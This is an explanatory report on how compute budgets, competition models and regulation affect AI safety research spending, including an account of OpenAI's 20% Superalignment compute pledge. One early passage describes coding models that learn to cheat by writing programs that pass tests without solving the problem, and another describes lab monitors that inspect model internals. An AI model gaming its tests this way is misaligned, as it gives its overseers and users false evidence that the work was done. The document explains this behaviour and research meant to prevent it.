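# How Compute, Energy and Regulation Affect the Funding and Output of AI Safety Research

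## What AI safety research needs and who pays for it

AI safety research is work to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended, to understand them, or to detect and limit the harm they can do. Most current work concerns general-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ safety researchers, but they also sell products and do capability research, which is work to make AI systems able to do more. These activities share engineers and chips, so a rival's new model, a shortage of electricity or a change in the law can alter how much safety research happens.

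*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes technical safety research as work to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The agenda, which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers assessing risks, building reliable systems, controlling them once they are running, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. It also states that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts.

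### Alignment, interpretability and capability research

Alignment is the part of safety research that aims to make models act as their developers and users intend. One example, from Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, is inoculation prompting. Models that learn to code sometimes learn to cheat by writing programs that pass the tests without solving the problem. The researchers trained a model on examples of this cheating but added instructions to cheat to the training prompts, and the model did not learn to cheat. The idea is that the instructions already account for the behaviour, so training is less likely to make it a general habit.

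Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, so that people can explain or predict its behaviour. A model's internal activity is a very long list of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network, to split this activity into features that people can try to interpret. For example, one feature might become active whenever the text concerns a particular city. Companies already use internal activity to monitor models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. A monitoring system's overhead is the compute it uses as a percentage of the compute used by the model it monitors.

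Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives work on better reinforcement learning algorithms as an example of capability research. These algorithms train a model by rewarding good outputs, and improving them makes a model better at almost any task.

Some work belongs on both sides, and the standard example is training a model to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of a text. They trained it on examples of good answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked the model's answers from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 again to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback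 (RLHF).

The research succeeded as alignment work. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the new models, called InstructGPT, made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so the research also produced a better product. But following instructions could also make the models less safe. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

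People have long disagreed about whether RLHF was safety research. Anthropic argued that it was, because later safety techniques built on it and because useful alignment work gives developers a commercial reason to do more. Anthropic sells the resulting models and so has an interest in that answer, though anyone can check the claim about later techniques against the research history. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many of the scores rise with general capability and training compute, so a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as a safety advance. The paper proposes to count only goals that are empirically separable from general capability as safety research. Much instruction-following work would fail that test but meet Anthropic's criteria, so two labs doing identical work could honestly report quite different amounts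 of safety research.

InstructGPT also illustrates the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of a comparable unsafe one. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training reversed most of the decline. They warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

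### People, computing power and access

Safety research needs people who can do it, but it is hard to establish how many there are. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported an estimate by the data firm Glass.ai, based on LinkedIn profiles and other public pages, that four labs had 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Three of the labs said the figure was too low but didn't provide their own.

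AI safety research also needs compute, meaning computing power, for both training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which happens each time somebody asks it a question. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have made inference much more expensive. Inoculation prompting requires training runs, while testing a model for dangerous behaviour mostly requires inference.

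A shortage of compute can hold back a well-staffed team. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024, wrote when he resigned that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work gave Fortune (2024) the same account, and one source said the shortage stymied the team's more ambitious ideas. Two years later, OpenAI still said that compute limits research progress and may matter more as AI takes over other parts of the job.

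The remaining input is access to advanced models, the only one that money alone does not buy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and the most capable were the least transparent. Outside researchers can usually pay to query these models, but interpretability research requires the models' parameters, which labs seldom share. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a partial substitute, but Casper and Mindermann estimate that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability.

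How much that lag matters depends on whether safety problems look the same in weaker models. Anthropic argued that they often do not, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. It conceded that safety researchers who need frontier models also need somebody to build them, and that building them may speed up what those researchers worry about.

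### Labs, philanthropy and governments

Frontier labs pay for research by their own staff, and they can supply people, compute and model access together. Few other organizations could build a leading system to study, since developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Labs also choose the questions, however, and their safety teams have to compete with colleagues whose work brings in revenue.

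Philanthropic foundations and individual donors make grants to universities, nonprofit organisations and independent researchers. The grants cover salaries and rented chips, but researchers still need the owner's permission to access a closed model.

Governments fund academic research and run institutes such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. They can also pass laws that require companies to spend their own money on safety. Much of what companies now do on safety began as voluntary promises. One example is the safety framework, a company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

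### How to count compute

People count compute in operations (single arithmetic steps), in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into another with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{chip's peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

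Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it actually achieves. The assumed chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. At 15% utilisation, the bottom of the assumed range for ordinary training, the same run costs $3.7 million. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than big training runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, so research accounts for a larger share of spending than of operations.

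To compare companies that use different chips, analysts often convert everything into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Comparisons can vary a good deal with the unit. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity at the end of 2025, according to a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, but its reported cloud spending over the year was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap.

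### Why a safety share needs its denominator

A safety share is the fraction of a total, such as all compute, research compute, staff or money, that goes to safety work. The percentage means little unless the reader knows which total was used.

Suppose a lab has a million identical chips and gives half of them to research, leaving the other half to serve customers. (The split is realistic: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 divided roughly evenly between research and development on one side and inference on the other.) If safety work takes 6% of the research half, it has 30,000 chips, which is 3% of the lab's total:

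$$0.06 \times 0.5 = 0.03$$

The lab could report a higher safety share by leaving out final training runs, which produce the released models. Denain and Wu put these at roughly 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If the same share applies here, 450,000 research chips remain, and safety work uses 6.7% of them. The lab can therefore truthfully report 3%, 6% or 6.7% for the same allocation of chips.

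Safety research can also lose compute while its share stays constant. Suppose demand surges and the lab moves 200,000 of its 500,000 research chips to serving customers, cutting every research team in proportion. Safety work still has 6% of research compute, but it now has 18,000 chips instead of 30,000.

News coverage can misstate the total that a percentage of compute refers to. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included figures on how it allocates compute. The company estimated that in one week of July, safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* instead reported that 6% to 12%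 of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring. The article seems to have merged the two measurements and applied them to a much larger total.

Even "all compute" is hard to define. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the lab may be unable to divert those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding them changes its figures by around 10 to 25%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload in chip-hours and label it by type, with monitoring kept separate from research. This would settle the denominator, but someone would still have to decide which research counts as capability work, a question the paper discusses in a whole supplement.

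### How outside pressure reaches safety work

Outside pressure can change a lab's total budget. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. When spending grows that fast, safety work can get more compute even if its share falls. If the total quadruples while the share halves, the safety team has twice as much as before. When a lab or foundation runs short of money, safety work can get less even if its share rises.

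Pressure can also change the share of compute that goes to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra for safety must come from one of the other two. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives, while taking it from customers doesn't change when they arrive.

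Even if a lab's budget and the share it spends on safety stay fixed, the kind of safety work it does may change. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems, extended its monitoring and paused some training for two weeks. Building secure test environments is necessary safety work, but it is different from long-term research on how models form goals. Commercial deadlines can also shift effort towards work that makes the next product fit to release.

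Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally keeps its capability research private to avoid speeding up the field. The case for publishing safety research is stronger. Casper and Mindermann compare sharing it to the practice of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. The comparison works best for results with little commercial value, such as methods for testing risks, and less well for techniques like RLHF, which competitors can also use to build better products.

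## How competition and the price of compute divide spending between safety and performance

A lab that moves compute from capability research to safety may lose ground to a rival that does not. If the rival then causes a disaster, the careful lab suffers along with everyone else. Economists and AI researchers study this problem with race models, which are mathematical models in which developers compete for a prize and can improve their chances of winning by taking less care. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so researchers cannot use them to forecast how dangerous the real competition is. The models are more useful for identifying which facts would determine whether a policy helps.

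In earlier race models, each developer had a fixed ability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead models developers who buy compute and choose how to split it between safety and performance. The model can therefore be used to study whether cheaper compute makes AI safer or more dangerous.

### How the model works

Each lab buys compute at a price of $r$ per unit. It uses an amount $X_p$ to improve performance, meaning how capable its system is, and an amount $X_s$ to improve safety. The results are

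$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

Here $p$ is the lab's performance and $s$ is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so $s = 4$ means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly results improve with more compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result.

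The remaining parameter, $\theta$, is the safety tax. When $\theta$ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe, so any gain in performance lowers $s$ unless the lab also spends more on safety. When it is negative, performance and safety improve together. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a possible example, because few people would buy one that drove well but crashed often.

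A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so a lab with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, and the chance $\sigma$ that none does is the product of every lab's $s/(1+s)$. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the others get nothing. If there is one, every lab pays a cost $d$. A lab with a chance $q$ of winning therefore expects

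$$u = \sigma q - (1-\sigma)d - r(X_s + X_p)$$

The labs all choose at once. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own. The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues wrote a program that starts with a guess, works out each lab's best reply to the others, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. They checked each of their general claims at a limited number of parameter values and describe them as robust observations about the model rather than proofs.

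### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

Substituting the formula for performance into the formula for safety gives

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}} X_s^{\alpha} X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

If a lab multiplies both amounts of compute by $c$, then $s$ is multiplied by $c^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. More compute therefore makes the lab safer if $\alpha > \theta\beta$ and more dangerous if $\alpha < \theta\beta$.

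This explains the paper's main result about prices. When the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if $\theta > \alpha/\beta$. Labs buy less compute when it is expensive, and buying less improves safety only if performance was growing faster than the labs' ability to keep it safe. (The paper's introduction words the condition the other way round, but its abstract and its formal claim agree on this version.)

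Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so the threshold for $\theta$ is 1. The price of compute falls, and two identical labs each buy four times as much without changing how they split it between safety and performance. Their performance doubles. If both began with $s = 4$, the chance that neither caused a disaster was 64% before the price fell. The table gives the results for three values of $\theta$. The last column shows the share of compute each lab would need to devote to safety to double its performance without lowering $s$, assuming that share was originally 10%.

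| $\theta$ | Change in $s$ | New chance of no disaster | Safety share needed to keep $s$ at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 72% | 5% |
| 1 | no change | 64% | 10% |
| 2 | × 0.5 | 44% | 31% |

Safety can therefore rise or fall while the safety share stays constant. A lab that keeps the share at 10% while its compute quadruples becomes safer if $\theta$ is 0.5 and more dangerous if $\theta$ is 2.

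The example keeps the split fixed to simplify the arithmetic. In equilibrium, labs also adjust the split when the price changes, but in Jensen and colleagues' numerical solutions the effect of price still reverses at the same threshold.

### Cheap compute for one lab

A government or cloud company could also offer cheap compute to one lab and not to its rivals. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies already do this through partnerships like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. In their model, a large enough subsidy to a single lab brings the chance of a safe outcome as close to 100% as the funder wants. The other labs can no longer compete, so the subsidised lab can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

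Unless $\theta$ is low, however, a smaller subsidy for one lab at first lowers safety, for much the same reason that a general price cut does. The result for large subsidies also depends on the prize having a fixed value. If a more capable system were worth more, the leading lab would have a reason to keep spending on performance even with no rivals left.

Subsidising the more careful lab is not always the better choice. Jensen and colleagues modelled two labs, one that knew how hard safety is and one that thought it was easier. When only the winner could cause a disaster and the second lab was very overconfident, it was better to subsidise the careful lab. But when the careful lab was only somewhat more careful, subsidising it often made a disaster more likely.

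They also tried defining the more careful lab as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. For many parameter values, safety was higher when the subsidy went to the less careful lab. That lab reacts more strongly to competition, so if its rival gets a discount, it reduces safety to keep up. If it gets the discount itself, it faces less pressure, and the careful lab does not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

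Productivity also matters. In one set of examples, one lab was twice as good as the other at turning compute into performance, and a subsidy halved the price of compute for one of them. When the safety tax was moderately high, subsidising the more productive lab was best, because a bigger lead allowed it to be more careful. When the tax was even higher, subsidising neither lab was best.

### Rivals, hostility and secrecy

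Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first model of this kind. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity $e$, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

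If $n$ teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety of size $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s \times e$ to the team. The cut also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with a maximum of 1. When $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams entirely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies, where enmity could be low because coming second still pays or because a disaster would damage the economy they all depend on.

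More recent work also finds that extra competitors are dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

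Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the same cutoff and raises it when the number is above. With few firms, the extra resources can leave each one more to spend on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues thus agree with Jensen and colleagues that restricting compute can backfire, but they find that this depends on the number of firms, while Jensen and colleagues find that it depends on the safety tax.

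Models differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, letting two maximally hostile teams see each other's capability raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that secrecy makes restraint harder. Their model has two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. When the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium they found is racing. When it is high, the firms hold back, and in between either outcome is possible. A firm that can hide its progress until release has more to gain by breaking an informal truce, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

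Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are more realistic on this point, because real labs watch each other's releases and respond over several years. Their model has a different weakness for studying research funding, because in it safety improves at a fixed rate regardless of how much anyone spends.

### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

A lab that receives discounted compute does not have to use it safely. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies the alternative, which is to base penalties and rewards on how developers behave. In its model, developers punish or reward each other, giving up some of their own speed to slow down an unsafe rival or help a safe one. Jensen and colleagues instead describe the paper as work on government taxes and subsidies.

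The race takes many rounds. In the baseline model, which *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced, developers who follow safety rules pay an extra cost and move at speed 1. Those who ignore them move at a higher speed $v$ but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. When the final prize is large, there are two thresholds for the probability of a setback:

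$$1 - \frac{1}{v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If ignoring the rules makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and they take it. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that safe behaviour spreads without intervention. Intervention is needed only between the two, where everyone would be better off if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads because an unsafe developer finishes before a safe one and wins the whole prize.

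Punishment strong enough to stop an unsafe rival completely makes safe behaviour win throughout the middle range, but in other conditions it slows innovation that would have been worth the risk. Rewards avoided that problem in several scenarios and sometimes made development faster as well as safe. A regulator who is unsure how large the risk is therefore has some reason to prefer rewards. One way to offer them would be a compute discount only for labs that meet a safety standard, and Jensen and colleagues suggest such contracts as a topic for future work.

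Evidence about how people behave in such a race is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but added to the player's own chance of a setback. The researchers had planned to test whether people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and found no difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

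In analyses not planned in advance, players were much more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also took more risks when they were behind, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. If labs behave the same way, increasing their losses from an accident might improve safety less than reducing the pressure to catch up. However, the players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

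### What labs would spend and what would be best

Jensen and colleagues' formula shows why competing labs spend too little on safety. A slight improvement in the chance of a safe outcome benefits one lab in proportion to $q + d$, its chance of winning plus the loss it would avoid in a disaster. The benefit to all $n$ labs together is proportional to $1 + nd$. For identical labs, the private benefit is $1/n$ of the total, so each of five labs counts only a fifth of the value of its own safety work. In the model, performance adds nothing to the labs' combined payoff because it only changes who wins a fixed prize. The model therefore exaggerates the waste, since better AI is also useful to customers.

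*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its illustrative example, each lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan chose both figures as inputs and fitted the strength of competition to match them. A common rule that maximised the labs' combined payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute and the risk to 6%. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the benefit is much smaller.

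Gan also tested a requirement that every lab raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. Risk falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond by raising capability research to 75% of compute. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. Funders of safety research outside the labs could lose part of their benefit in the same way.

Even a rule that was ideal for the labs would ignore most of the harm to everyone else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what society as a whole should pay. At the best level of spending,

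$$\frac{\text{spending on reducing risk}}{\text{consumption}} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is roughly 180, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is about $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

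Jones's full baseline calculation gave 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the simulations gave at least 1%. None of these calculations include the welfare of future generations.

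In 33% of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to produce this result. Jones assumed a range for the effectiveness of spending and had no data on what safety research achieves, so the case for very large budgets depends on how effective the spending is, which is unknown.

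One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure for all purposes at an annual rate of just under $40 billion. Current safety spending would be far too low even if Jones's 1% were several times too high, provided that the extra money could actually reduce risk.

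Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, to pay for safety research. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a GPU tax would raise the price of compute, and its direct effect on safety would depend on the safety tax, $\theta$. If $\theta$ is above the threshold, the higher price and the research funded by the GPU tax would both make AI safer. If $\theta$ is below it, the higher price would make the labs' own systems less safe, and the research would have to offset that before it produced any net gain in safety.

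### How realistic the assumptions are

Jensen and colleagues' model has a fixed number of labs. In reality, expensive compute might drive out smaller labs, and cheap compute might attract new ones. In most of the other race models, fewer competitors means less risk. Expensive compute could therefore improve safety even when $\theta$ is below the threshold, and cheap compute could be more dangerous than the formula implies.

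The model also treats compute as the only input. Jensen and colleagues reasonably defend this choice by arguing that compute is central to AI progress and that labs can adjust their purchases of it faster than they can hire. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also lists data, algorithms and skilled people as key inputs. A lab facing higher compute prices could pay researchers to find more efficient algorithms. And if safety work depends more on people and less on chips than capability research does, expensive compute would slow progress on performance more than progress on safety.

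The model also leaves out customers. Gan's earlier work on compute allocation included them and found that, in the baseline, if customers would receive less than about 63.5% of all compute once capability research ends, they lose less when extra safety compute is taken from capability research. Above that level, they lose less when it is taken from their own share straight away.

Many experiments have found that performance follows a power law, but there is less support for assuming that safety does. For safety, Jensen and colleagues rely on a few benchmarks where scores improved with compute. If a model scores better on these because it is larger and more capable, the results are evidence of a negative $\theta$ but provide little evidence about $\alpha$, which concerns compute spent on safety itself. *Safetywashing* found that many safety scores do rise with general capability. Gan instead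 assumed that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute, so quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

The biggest gap is that no one has measured $\theta$. Jensen and colleagues chose values for it to illustrate their results. InstructGPT suggests that $\theta$ may be low for some everyday kinds of safety, since its developers reversed most of the lost performance with little extra compute. If Anthropic is right that some dangers appear only in systems near human level, $\theta$ could rise as models improve. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the compute spent on safety and on performance separately and see how the chance of a disaster changed, which existing benchmarks do not measure.

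## How much computing power labs give to safety

Gan assumed a starting point of 5% when modelling a rule that would force labs to raise the share of computing power they give to safety. Available figures for real labs range from 1% to 20%, but they are hard to compare. Some came from companies and others from unnamed employees, the percentages are of different totals, and the 20% is a promise rather than a measurement. All the figures are for OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't show what share Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI give to safety.

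### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI set a goal of working out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) reported that the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

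The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, which excludes chips it bought later, though many people took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would have. The difference is large because the company has grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of that is 17,000, which is a fifth of 85,000. So if OpenAI had secured fewer than 85,000 H100-equivalents by July 2023, the full 20% would amount to less than 1% of its compute at the end of 2025.

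It was also unclear how quickly OpenAI had to deliver. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The wording allows all of these because "compute" can mean either chips, in which case the team would have a fifth of them throughout the four years, or a fixed total of chip-hours, which could be delivered evenly or mostly at the end.

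Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The table shows what the team would get under each reading.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

A team that received 2 units in its first year would have a tenth of the amount due under the top row and the full amount due under the bottom row. OpenAI's promise did not rule out the bottom row, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI meant it when announcing an urgent four-year project, since results from the final year would come too late to shape the work.

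### What the Superalignment team received

In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it had never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total, under any interpretation of that figure they recognised. OpenAI allocated compute through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could request "flex compute", but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

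The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never resumed work at the company, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. The first account suggests that the team's compute depended heavily on one person's standing, while the second suggests that OpenAI never gave the project the priority it had announced.

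All of this comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have been angry about how the company treated their team. They also had something to lose by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred former staff from criticising the company and threatened their shares if they did. (Altman said that he had not known about the threat, that OpenAI had never carried it out, and that the company was changing the agreements.) Leike complained about compute publicly under his own name, adding that it was "getting harder and harder to get this crucial research done". The evidence that the team was short of chips is therefore good, though nobody told Kahn how many it received.

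OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, after Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence were still at the company.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They did not address the refused requests. Kahn reads their reply as favouring tests on models under development over theoretical work on how to make much more powerful models safe. Both are safety research by most definitions, but OpenAI had announced the 20% for research on superintelligence.

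### From superintelligence to safety in general

In the summer of 2024, a few US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The company answered that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said it was still upholding the commitment, which had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Altman posted the same explanation.

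OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports its statement that the compute was never meant for one team alone. One passage introduced the new team and dedicated the 20% "to this effort", which sounds like compute for the team. Another dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", described the team as OpenAI's main basic research bet, and added that the company expected many teams to contribute. The announcement gives less support for extending the purpose from superintelligence to AI safety in general. Checking whether the next version of ChatGPT will explain how to make a weapon is clearly AI safety, but few readers of the announcement would have expected that work to use up the compute for controlling superintelligence.

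The broader wording makes the promise much easier to keep. In the example above, the less generous readings require 20 units over four years. If OpenAI's other safety teams were already using 4 units a year, their use would count for 16 of the 20 without OpenAI reallocating any computing power.

OpenAI's answer and Kahn's report can both be accurate, because Kahn's sources described what one team received, while OpenAI described what the whole company would do by a later date. The four years end in July 2027, so on the most lenient reading, OpenAI could still keep the promise by using most of the compute in the final months. To prove that it had kept the promise, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much it had since used for safety, and which projects it had counted.

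### The New Yorker's 1 to 2%

According to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Superalignment had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The team had been disbanded nearly two years earlier. The magazine's wider investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei has an interest in how OpenAI looks, but he left the company before the team existed, so his notes cannot be the source of the figure.

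The number fits Kahn's account, in which the team never got close to 20%. It also matches the slowest schedule the promise could be read to allow, with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years. OpenAI would then have had to give the team a huge increase in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team before the first year ended.

The age of the chips could make the real share smaller still. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips, of which 200 are old and run at a third of the speed of the others. A team with 20 of the old ones has 2% of the chips but only 0.8% of the computing power:

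$$\frac{20 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{800 + 200 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.008$$

The old chips' speed matters only if the 1 to 2% is a share of chips, because a share of operations would already account for it. Old chips also tend to have less memory, which makes it harder to experiment on the largest models, the ones the team most needed to study.

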